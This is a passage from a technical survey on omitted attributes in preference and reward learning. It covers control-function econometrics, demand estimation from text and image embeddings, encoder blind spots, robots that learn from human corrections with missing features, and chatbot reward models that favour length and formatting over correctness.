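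A related problem arises when an attribute is either present or absent, like pay-per-view. Its residual can't be independent of the prediction, as the residual for price can, because the outcome is always 0 or 1 and the possible residuals therefore depend on the prediction. Imbens and Wooldridge knew of no two-step method that handled such an attribute in a probit. Wooldridge (2015), in *Control Function Methods in Applied Econometrics*, describes approximate solutions but calls them more controversial. An on/off instrument is less of a problem. Newey and Stouli (2018), in *Control Variables, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Structural Functions*, prove that such an instrument can identify effects if the analyst restricts how the endogenous attribute and the control enter the model.

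### One comparison per answer

Petrin and Train point out that item constants fail in housing data, where most houses sell once or not at all. They cite a study of energy-saving light bulbs in which 65% of the weekly market shares in individual shops were zero. Preference data are similarly sparse, and the control function suits them because it doesn't use market shares.

For a chatbot, the endogenous attribute might be length. The developer would predict the length of each answer from the prompt and the generator's settings, take the residual, and fit

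log odds of A over B = w·(x_A − x_B) + λ(μ_A − μ_B)

The first step needs no ratings. A developer can generate hundreds of answers to a prompt under each setting and measure their average length almost exactly, whereas Petrin and Train had to estimate their price equation from 172 markets. The developer also knows every setting that went into an answer, such as the system prompt and the sampling temperature, and can assign settings at random, which guarantees that nothing about the raters influenced them. Economists usually have to argue that nothing about the buyers influenced their instrument.

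An instruction to be brief may halve the length of every answer, which removes 50 words from a short one and 400 from a long one. Residuals from the first step, if measured in words, would then vary more without the instruction than with it, so they wouldn't be independent of it. Imbens and Wooldridge note that the first step can transform the attribute even if the choice model does not. Here the logarithm of length would work, because halving subtracts the same amount from every logarithm.

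Other attributes fit the method less well than a word count, which takes many values and can be measured without error. Whether an answer has bullet points is yes-or-no, like pay-per-view. Politeness may be continuous, but a developer would probably measure it with an imperfect classifier. *Marginal Effects for Probit and Tobit with Endogeneity* (Evdokimov, Kalnina and Zeleneev, 2023) shows that when an attribute is both endogenous and measured with error, the method still recovers the weights in a probit, but the data give only a range for the effect on choice probabilities.

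### An instruction to be brief

Random assignment ensures that the instruction is unrelated to the raters and prompts, but not that it affects ratings only through length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones. A chatbot told to be brief may drop evidence as well as padding.

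In a hypothetical example, the raters of world 2 dislike length (−1 per hundred words) but value coverage (2 per unit), which the representation lacks. Among answers written under the same setting, coverage again rises by one unit per hundred words. As before, a probit halves every weight, so the correct weight on length is −0.5 on its scale. Without correction, the estimate is +0.5, which has the wrong sign.

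Now the developer adds an instruction to be brief for half the answers, chosen at random. Let k be the units of coverage lost per hundred words the instruction removes. Removing a hundred words this way changes utility by 1 − 2k, so the control function estimates the weight on length as (−1 + 2k)/2. The weight on the residual is 1 − k.

| Coverage lost per hundred words removed (k) | Estimated weight on length (correct value −0.5) | Weight on the residual |
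|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The method works if the instruction removes only padding. If it also removes coverage, the estimate is too high and the reward model is too favourable to length. When k is above 0.5, even the sign of the estimate is wrong. If brevity instead improved the omitted attribute, for instance because the chatbot left out claims it was likely to get wrong, the estimate would be too low and the reward model would penalise length too heavily.

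When k = 1, the instruction shortens answers in the same way that they vary naturally, so the correction has no effect and the weight stays at +0.5. The residual gets no weight, so the test finds no endogeneity. A developer who trusted the test would wrongly conclude that the uncorrected reward model was fine.

Other settings have similar side effects. A hard limit on word count can cut an answer off mid-sentence, which raters will notice. Raising the temperature may change length, but it also makes word choice more random. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) is about reward models that rely on several correlated features, each of which gives some information about quality. A setting that shifts one of those features is likely to shift others.

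The developer can follow Nevo and compare estimates from different settings. If an instruction to be brief and an instruction to skip the introduction imply different weights on length, at least one instruction is invalid, assuming that the weight is the same for all answers. If the weights agree, the instructions may still share a flaw, since both could remove useful content. A more direct check is to have experts grade the correctness and coverage of a sample of answers written with and without the instruction. This was not possible with the cable subscribers' data, because nobody could assign an operator's prices at random and then inspect the programmes. However, experts can grade only the attributes that someone has thought of, and raters may be responding to others.

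## Product choices predicted from text and images

If the problem is that the data lacks some attributes, the obvious remedy is to record more of them. A photograph of a chair shows its design, and reviewers mention whether it wobbles. A pretrained network can turn both the photograph and the reviews into embeddings, the same kind of input that reward models use. A rich enough embedding might capture every important attribute, making other corrections unnecessary.

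In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025), Compiani, Morozov and Seiler tested part of this idea by using photographs, descriptions and reviews to stand in for qualities that are hard to put in a table, such as visual design. Economists have long complained about this difficulty, and one remarked in 1994 that applying the usual models to champagne would require quantifying the bubbles.

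### Ten books and a second choice

A network first converts each product's text or image into hundreds of numbers. That is too many for a demand model, so the researchers apply principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the products' embeddings differ most. The resulting components, e_j for product j, enter a logit:

U_ij = δ_j − α_i·p_ij + θ_i·e_j + ε_ij

Here δ_j is the item constant and p_ij is the price that buyer i faces. The weights α_i and θ_i are random coefficients, which vary across buyers according to an estimated distribution. The average of θ_i is zero because the item constants already include each product's average appeal, so the embedding only has to capture which products appeal to the same people.

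This matters when a product disappears or becomes more expensive. In a plain logit, without θ, the buyers of a withdrawn book switch to the other books in proportion to their popularity. With θ, someone who chose a self-help book probably has weights that favour such books, and so will probably choose another self-help book.

In the experiment, 9,265 people chose one of ten bestsellers after seeing covers, plot descriptions, reviews and basic facts such as genre. They then chose again from the other nine. The researchers randomized the prices and the order of the books, so they needed no instrument for price. They fitted each model to first choices alone and used it to predict the second choices. First choices contain some information about substitution because a high price for one thriller may lead people to choose another.

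| Information about the books | Reduction in prediction error, compared with plain logit |
|---|---|
| Titles | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 7.0% |
| Recorded attributes | 11.7% |
| Plot descriptions | 17% |
| Reviews | 23% |

Of the people who first chose *Dopamine Detox*, a self-help book, 35% switched to *Don't Believe Everything You Think*. The plain logit predicted 14%, the model with recorded attributes 22% and the model with reviews 27%. The review model did badly on a fantasy novel, *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King*. Among people who first chose that novel, the most common second choice was another book in the same series (28%), but the model predicted 10% for that book and ranked a mystery first.

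The choices were hypothetical, since nobody had to buy a book. The test is still demanding, because the researchers measured substitution directly and did not use those measurements to fit the model. The result supports using embeddings to describe which products are alike. It is much weaker evidence that embeddings can measure how good a product is, because the item constants captured that in this experiment. A reward model usually has no item constants, so its embedding has to capture quality as well as similarity.

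### Predicting from the cover

The cover images helped predict choices largely because they reveal genre. The fantasy covers had dark colours, skulls, swords and golden roses, while the self-help covers were plain. Putting skulls on the cover of a self-help book would change its embedding but not its contents. Compiani and colleagues therefore interpret the link between embeddings and choices as a correlation. They recommend their method for predicting the effects of new prices or withdrawn products, and warn against using it when firms might redesign products. Reviews can be a problem even when only the price changes, because reviewers comment on price, using words like "overpriced".

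Rich embeddings also do not solve the problem of endogenous prices. The researchers applied their method to Amazon purchases, and it fitted the data better than the plain logit in all 40 product categories. In some categories, however, the estimated weight on price was positive, as it had been for most cable subscribers without a correction. The researchers think prices were correlated with changes in demand that neither the embeddings nor the item constants captured.

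The compression may be to blame, since keeping a few components out of hundreds discards information. Jin (2026), in *Estimation of BLP models with high-dimensional controls*, raises this concern and keeps all the characteristics as control variables, even if they outnumber the markets in the data. The method uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, to find the characteristics that matter. It then estimates the weight on price from the part of the instrument that the characteristics don't predict, so small mistakes in the selection have little effect on the estimate.

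The method assumes that a few characteristics explain most of the variation in choices. That is plausible for a list of product specifications but less obviously so for an embedding, where one attribute may be spread over many numbers. The method also still needs an instrument for price, because adding hundreds of controls can make ξ smaller, but what remains may still be correlated with price.

### When the embedding is a faulty measure

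Compiani and colleagues treated the embedding as if it were the attribute that readers care about. Christensen and Compiani (2026) drop that assumption in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*. The networks learned to classify pictures or predict words, and principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not buyers care about them. An embedding can therefore improve predictions but still be a poor measure of the attribute.

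Adding more buyers does not average out this kind of error. An embedding that puts two similar thrillers too far apart does so for every buyer, whereas mistakes in surveyed incomes differ from household to household. The embedding's error resembles ξ, which is also the same each time someone judges an item.

Error in the embedding affects a prediction twice, first when the analyst estimates the weights and again when the analyst uses them. A noisy embedding explains choices poorly, so the estimated variation in θ shrinks. In the extreme, this variation reaches zero and the model reduces to the plain logit that the embedding was meant to improve on.

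Christensen and Compiani's correction uses the mistakes that the model makes on the choices in the data. For data on individual buyers, it is

corrected prediction = average of [k_i + c_i·(d_i − σ_i)]

where k_i is the original prediction for buyer i, d_i records what the buyer chose, σ_i contains the model's probabilities for those choices, and c_i is a set of weights.

A simplified example shows how the weights work. Let γ be the strength with which readers of book A also like book B. Its true value is 1, but the embedding puts the books too far apart, so the fitted model implies 0.6. Suppose a share 0.10 + 0.20γ of A's readers would switch to B if A disappeared. The true share is 30%, but the model predicts 22%. Suppose also that a share 0.15 + 0.05γ of all people choose B when A is expensive. This share is 20% in the data, but the model implies 18%. The first share rises four times as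 fast with γ as the second, so the correction gives the 2-point gap between data and model a weight of 4. Adding the resulting 8 points to 22% gives the correct 30%.

The correction is exact here because both relationships are straight lines. When they are curved, the correction leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the error in γ, so the embedding must already be fairly good. In the formal theory, the error in γ must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of buyers, so that its square shrinks faster than the sampling error. The researchers provide one test of whether the error is small enough and another of whether the embedding has too few dimensions.

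They simulated 10,000 buyers choosing among ten products. The table shows how often the corrected 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| Correlation between embedding and true attribute | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 95.7% |
| 0.85 | 91.0% |
| 0.70 | 81.6% |

Without the correction, the estimates moved towards the plain logit's estimates as the embedding got worse. Another simulation used Nevo's cereal data, in which Nevo himself had judged which cereals were mushy. The simulated analyst saw a slightly corrupted score, averaging 0.95 for mushy cereals and 0.05 for the rest. Even with this small error, the uncorrected intervals for switching between two firms' mushy cereals contained the true value well under half the time, while the corrected intervals contained it 97% of the time.

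The original review model identified the closest substitute for four of the ten real books, and the corrected model did so for seven. In the three cases that changed, the original model had chosen *Please Tell Me*, the most popular book, as a plain logit tends to do. One of the three was *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King*. The corrected model identified its closest substitute using the same first choices, so they contained enough information in this case, although Compiani and colleagues had suspected that they contained too little about such books. But three books out of ten is a small sample.

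Christensen and Compiani exclude predictions about what would happen if the hidden attribute itself changed. Their theory also covers only a fixed set of products that buyers have had the chance to choose. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, and those answers provide no gap between predicted and actual choices to learn from.

### Pictures that people can tell apart

The most extreme failure is an encoder that gives nearly the same vector to two things that people easily distinguish. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) documents this in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers searched for pairs of images whose cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction) was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces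 left or right, and people answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

A linear reward model can still assign different rewards to nearly equal vectors, but it needs large weights to do so. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, so giving them rewards that differ by 2 requires a weight vector of length at least 6.3. For a similarity of 0.6, the minimum is 2.2. Training usually discourages such large weights, which would also magnify irrelevant differences between other images.

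Larger encoders helped only a little. The researchers built a second test with 135 pairs covering nine kinds of visual detail, in which an encoder must match both images of a pair to their captions. Random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's CLIP models scored about 20%, a model with twelve times as many parameters scored 33%, and the best model scored 39%. *un²CLIP* (2025) points out that the original pairs were selected to make CLIP fail, so these scores don't show how often encoders fail on ordinary pictures. un²CLIP's method, which retrains CLIP to preserve more detail, clearly improved on the original models.

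Often the detail is still in the encoder. CLIP computes a vector for each of 576 patches of an image, plus one summary vector, but uses only the summary to match images with captions. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that uses the patch vectors from the same frozen encoder. On pairs of pictures that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP got 1.9% right and LLaVA got 93.2%. A version of LLaVA trained on the summary vector alone got 8.7%, while a comparable version trained with the patch vectors got 68.9%. Training CLIP on LLaVA's data didn't help, which indicates that CLIP failed on this attribute mainly because it relied on the summary vector.

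Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, instead give the encoder a question along with the picture, so that the vector can depend on what someone wants to know. Their version of the SigLIP encoder scored 76.3% on the 135 pairs, compared with 37.0% for the original, which is almost the same size. Their version also had extra training on 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer, so the question may not explain all of the improvement.

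The two scores may not be comparable either. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns that each kind of detail has only 15 pairs, so one pair is worth 6.67 points. Some of Mao and colleagues' category scores, such as 76.7%, fall between these steps, which suggests that they may have scored images one at a time. But each wrong image can make at most one pair wrong, so at least 53% of pairs would still be right, well above 37%. A harder problem for reward learning is that someone has to tell the encoder what to look for, which a developer can't do without knowing which attribute raters care about.

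Much newer systems also miss things that people see. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, showed people and models four views of a room, one rendered after the room was changed, and asked which view didn't fit. People were right 83.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, 39.7%. When the change was a rotated object, the scores were 76.0% and 7.2%. Poor encoding is only one possible explanation. In a smaller study, replacing a confusing view with a clear frontal one raised Astra Pro's score to 100% for deleted and swapped objects, so it could evidently detect those changes but had difficulty combining the views. Training on correct answers with explanations also raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 22% to 42%.

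### What a larger network can add

For a reward model, what matters is whether the attribute can be computed from the model's input. A network that encodes the relevant history can detect a wrong treaty date, even if its current summary vector doesn't represent the error. A larger network may store more facts, and training on suitable ratings can make the summary vector represent such errors. With too few of these ratings, the network may instead learn something that correlates with correctness, as the book model learned genre from skulls and roses.

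Suppose raters click on the links in an answer and mark it down if a link is dead. The text doesn't show whether a link works, so a network of any size can at best estimate how often such links work. To do better, the developer could have a program open each link and add the result to the input.

Developers can often find out whether the reward model's input lacks an attribute that raters are using. They can look for pairs on which raters agree but the model predicts an even split, then show those pairs to new raters who see exactly what the model receives, with the links disabled. If the new raters make the same choices as the original ones, the input contains enough information, and a better network or more training may find it. If the new raters split evenly, the attribute is probably missing from the input, and a larger network is unlikely to help.

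## Robots corrected for something outside their feature list

A robot arm in someone's kitchen has to respond to a push within moments, even if the person is reacting to something its reward function doesn't contain. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using an arm that carries a mug of coffee to a table. The arm has gripped the mug at the wrong angle, so the user turns the mug upright by hand. The arm's reward function includes only the distance from the table, not the mug's tilt.

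### How a push becomes a false weight

The arm follows the path with the highest reward, w·x, where x is the average height of the hand above the table. When someone pushes, the software estimates the path the person wanted by bending the planned path in the direction of the push. The standard rule then changes the weight in proportion to the change in height:

w_new = w + α(x_pushed − x_planned)

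Here α is the step size. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, which reverses the signs. The rule assumes that people's pushes improve the path, as measured by the represented attributes.

Suppose turning the mug upright also accidentally lowers the path from 30 cm to 25 cm. If α is 0.1 per centimetre, the weight on height falls by 0.5, and the arm carries the mug closer to the table, which nobody wanted. If the next adjustment raises the path by 4 cm, the weight goes back up by 0.4. In Bobu and colleagues' demonstration of this case, the arm's path became noisy and oscillated.

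This can happen even when tilt and height are uncorrelated. Accidental rises and falls would largely cancel out in a large data set, but the arm replans after every push, before they can. Such accidents are also common. When the researchers asked 12 people to correct one attribute of the arm's movement, their pushes noticeably changed others too.

### Learning less from a puzzling push

Someone who wanted the mug lower would push straight down. Twisting the wrist is a laborious way to lower it, which suggests that the person wanted something else. Bobu and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Let u be the actual push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the represented attributes by the same amount. Their estimate of how well those attributes explain the push is

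β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push, k is the number of joints and λ is the weight people put on saving effort. The formula is a maximum-likelihood estimate from a model in which wasted effort becomes exponentially less likely, at a rate set by β.

For an arm with seven joints and λ = 1, a downward push with a squared size of 10 gives β̂ = 7/(2 × 0.5) = 7 if the gentlest equivalent push has a squared size of 9.5. A twist with the same squared size gives β̂ = 7/(2 × 9) ≈ 0.39 if a push with a squared size of 1 would have lowered the hand just as much.

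To interpret such values, the researchers used recorded pushes from people whom they had told what to correct. Comparing β̂ with these records gives q, the probability that a new push concerns a represented attribute. (The calculation of q also takes into account how the push changed the attributes.) The rule becomes

w_new = w + αq(x_pushed − x_planned)

With q = 1, this is the standard rule. With q = 0.1, turning the mug upright changes the weight on height by only −0.05.

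In a user study, 12 people corrected the arm in four tasks, using both rules without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the arm carried the mug too high, and in the other two it held the mug at the wrong angle. For each fault, the reward contained the relevant attribute in one task but not in the other. When the attribute was missing, the cautious rule produced paths closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When it was present, the two rules did not differ significantly, although 12 people are too few to rule out a small loss.

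Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046). But they didn't rate the arm significantly higher on doing the task as they wanted or on understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the method prevents a false lesson about height but can't teach the arm about tilt, so the user will have to straighten the next mug too.

### A wrong explanation that fits

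*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along a whole path. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(β·w·x), where the weight vector w always has length 1. Because that length is fixed, an omitted attribute shrinks β instead of the weights, so a low β is a warning sign that an attribute may be missing.

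The reward in these experiments had three attributes: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people first guided the robot's arm to keep a mug of coffee away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. The participants then guided the arm to keep the mug away from their own bodies, but the reward had no attribute for distance from a person. All the candidate weights were then about equally likely, and β was low for all of them, as the researchers had hoped.

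The result changed when participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from these the method inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a shorter route past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. Combining all 12 reduced the confidence, but only because some participants had happened to separate the two attributes.

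Only the part of the omitted value that the represented attributes don't predict makes the fit worse. The test based on price residuals has the opposite limitation, because it detects only the part that moves with price.

A poor fit can also have other causes. When participants tried to keep the mug close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The optimal path drops to the table at once and stays just above it, so a single natural demonstration looked like a noisy attempt. Together, the 12 demonstrations still indicated the correct weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing attribute from a wrong model of how people behave.

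They also expect detection to be harder with more flexible reward functions, because a flexible function can be fitted to almost any single demonstration. Only varied data can then reveal that a feature is missing. This is discouraging for chatbots, whose reward models are large neural networks. Ratings also lack the evidence that a robot gets from the effort a person puts into a correction, since clicking on answer A is as easy as clicking on answer B.

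### Teaching the missing feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) designed a procedure for a robot to ask for help when it detects a gap in its features. The robot updates its weights as usual if β̂ is above a threshold, and otherwise asks the user for several "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the user places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The missing feature should be strong at the start of each trace and fall steadily to zero.

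Each trace supplies many comparisons, because any earlier state should have more of the feature than any later one. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 comparisons. The software also treats the starting points of all traces as equal to one another, and likewise the end points. It then fits a small neural network φ with the same logit as a reward model, except that the winner of each comparison is the state with more of the feature rather than the better state. The robot adds φ to its list with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the push that its original features could not account for.

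The researchers compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to infer a reward from demonstrations. Both methods started with the same two known features and had to learn a third from 27 numbers describing the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. In all three tasks, FERL's reward was closer to the true one, whether it had few traces or many. Traces have the advantage of isolating one feature and including states, such as a mug directly above a laptop, that a good demonstration would avoid.

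Twelve users then taught three features in a simulator, with 10 traces for each. Their features were less accurate than an expert's but far better than an untrained network. With these features, FERL recovered the reward more accurately than the rival method did with expert demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught every feature from scratch. FERL still did better in most cases, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

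The researchers told users which feature to teach, but someone who stops a robot because its movement feels wrong may not know what the problem is, or may have something as vague as comfort in mind. Correlation is again a problem, because if every trace that moves away from the laptop also tips the mug, the network can't tell which to learn. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, so they used only one or the other for each feature. A robot without a thermometer also can't learn that the coffee is too hot, however many traces it gets.

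### How much a missing feature can cost

Teaching takes time, so it helps to know which gaps matter most. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, proposed a measure called the teaching risk. Suppose the true reward is w·f, where f lists all the features that matter and w has length 1. The learner sees only Af, where A is a matrix that may drop features or blend them together. The teaching risk is

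ρ = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v is a change in the features that the learner can't see. The risk is therefore the largest change in true reward that an invisible change of length 1 can cause.

This leads to a guarantee for a learner that imitates a teacher. Let ε be a limit on how far the learner's average features may differ from the teacher's, as the learner sees them. Let D be the greatest distance between the true average features of any two policies, and let σ be the smallest factor by which A scales a change perpendicular to all the invisible ones. Then the learner's true reward differs from the teacher's by less than

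ε/σ + ρD

A perfect imitation, as far as the learner can see, makes the first term vanish, but more demonstrations can't reduce the second.

Suppose the features are height and tilt, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and every combination is possible. The true weights are −0.6 on height and −0.8 on tilt. The table shows the risk for different sensors, along with the largest actual loss when the learner's readings match the teacher's exactly.

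| What the robot measures | Teaching risk | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Height only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tilt only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Height plus tilt, as one number | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Height minus tilt, as one number | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| Height and tilt separately | 0 | 0 |

A robot that measures only height should get a tilt sensor, which would eliminate the risk. But a single crude reading that rises with both faults is safer than a perfect measurement of only one, because it nearly matches the reward. The guaranteed limit on the loss can be loose. With height only, D is √2, so the limit is 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13, although the loss can't exceed 0.8. In Haug and colleagues' simulations, learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high.

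They also show that a teacher can sometimes give a better demonstration by behaving suboptimally. In a corridor of five cells, rewards rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, but the learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. An ideal teacher goes right and alternates between the last two cells. The learner could produce the same observations by going left and alternating between the two worst cells. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst imitation alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which loses much less reward.

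Another of their results helps explain why a poor fit can reveal an omitted attribute. If the teaching risk is above zero and the set of achievable feature averages has a smooth boundary, behaviour that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. But when the risk is small, that behaviour is almost optimal under one of them, and ordinary human error could easily hide the difference.

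Calculating the risk requires the true weights and the learner's matrix. A teacher who knows both can use the risk to decide what to teach next, but a robot can't use it to discover which features it lacks.

### When the person overlooks something

The robot can also represent something that the person has missed. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. She could reach the bakery through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is open, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows every route will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

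The researchers simulated this with mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid blocks. Some blocks had notches that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but mistook the notches for solid wall. It could reach pink without using them in only one of three mazes, so it went to yellow in the other two. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the walker understood the notches, inferred with high confidence that it preferred yellow.

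The alternative was to infer the walker's reward R and simplified picture of the maze, M, together:

P(R, M | path) ∝ P(path | R, M) · P(R, M)

This joint method correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink. Wanting pink but overlooking the notches would have produced exactly the observed paths, while a walker who wanted yellow would have gone to yellow in the first maze too.

Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's answers and at 0.76 with the standard method's. Those correlations are calculated from only four cases, so the 70% is better evidence that people take others' misunderstandings into account.

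A robot that relied on poor fit to detect errors might have missed this one, because a preference for yellow explained most of the walker's behaviour. The joint method avoided the error, but the researchers had given it a list of exactly what the walker might overlook. They acknowledge that real settings have countless possibilities, which a hand-written list can't cover.

### Asking about a feature by name

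Language models can now list the relevant features of a task from its description. This makes omissions less likely, but a person demonstrating the task may not pay attention to every feature on the list. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature i its own β_i for how much care the person takes over it. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(Σ β_i·w_i·x_i). If the demonstrations show no sign that the person cares about the distance to a laptop, the product β_i·w_i for that feature is zero. Either the person is indifferent to the distance (w_i = 0) or was concentrating on the mug (β_i = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which.

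Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, using simulations to determine how much variation is normal for each. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain about how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this distance into account. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these requests than with random ones.

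Giving new demonstrations is hard for someone who has already struggled to attend to everything at once. In October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced them with comparisons. The robot keeps its estimates for well-demonstrated features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare two paths, chosen to make the answer as informative as possible, and can explain which feature to focus on. In simulation, discarding the misleading estimates improved the reward of the chosen paths by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection.

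In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting estimates and the explanations improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. Participants rated their workload at about 17 out of 100 with explanations and about 25 without. The test favoured the method because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features instead of making it work them out.

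Focusing on one feature has a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the chosen paths got worse after more questions. Someone told to consider only the laptop reveals nothing about how much its safety matters compared with keeping the mug low. One participant raised the same problem, saying it was unclear how much priority to give the named feature.

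Both methods require the neglected feature to be on the robot's list already. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), also from October, covers features missing from the list. Its system, FLEX, starts from a spoken objection such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the current features cover the objection. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can then widen the feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. FLEX then uses demonstrations to set the feature weights.

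The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds features. On a scale where 1 is optimal behaviour, ALGAE scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The researchers report that FLEX consistently earned higher rewards than the methods they compared it with, and conclude that all three kinds of edit are necessary. The language model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so current models might judge objections more accurately.

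Words can distinguish attributes that are hard to tell apart from movements alone. A path that avoids both the user and the laptop could reflect a preference about either one, while "keep that away from me" refers only to the user. However, FLEX depends on users being able to say what is wrong, and on the robot having the data to compute the attribute they name.

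## Chatbot answers: length and format standing in for correctness

A programmer rating a chatbot's answer can run the code, and a historian can look up a date, but a reward model can do neither. Raters also see bold type and tables where the reward model receives asterisks and vertical bars. If raters prefer working code and the reward model can't distinguish it from broken code, training will teach the model to reward attributes that tend to accompany working code. Length and formatting are the best-studied examples.

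The substitution is easiest to see in reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A person preferred answer A because answer B contained historical errors. The reward model also chose A, but it called both answers factually correct and gave A's better structure as the reason. This choice would count as correct under a measure of accuracy on preference labels. When models chose the answer that people preferred, their reasons were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model built for the task. These models are old by now, and the researchers counted a reason as flawed if it didn't resemble the one a person had given, so they may have counted some sound reasons as flawed.

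### Measuring the preference for style

Longer answers win more often than shorter ones in most preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites rates of 56% to 63% across open data sets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. But a win rate can't show whether longer answers win because of their length or because they are more often right.

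RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2025, separates style from correctness. Each item has a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, both written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In the Easy ones the correct answer has the fuller style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the incorrect answer has the fuller style. Guessing would score 50% on each type.

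In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a widely used public data set, then trained it again after changing how much each pair counted.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The original model, trained on ordinary preference data, did worse than chance on the Hard comparisons. Reward models can do better than this. The same paper reports that the most robust models on RM-Bench were of similar or smaller size and were trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs.

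To find the new weights, the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network that still fitted the data well. For each training pair, they then calculated

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on a benchmark split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

across those versions. If the versions that fit a certain pair best do badly on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should raise the Hard loss. With this number for every pair and every split, the researchers could solve for weights that would make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and then retrain it.

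A rough estimate of the effects of correctness and style assumes that the score differences between correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed, with the same spread in all three splits. In the original model, correctness contributed 0.54 standard deviations to the score difference and a fuller style about 0.67. After reweighting, correctness contributed 0.50 and style 0.23. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognising a correct answer, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

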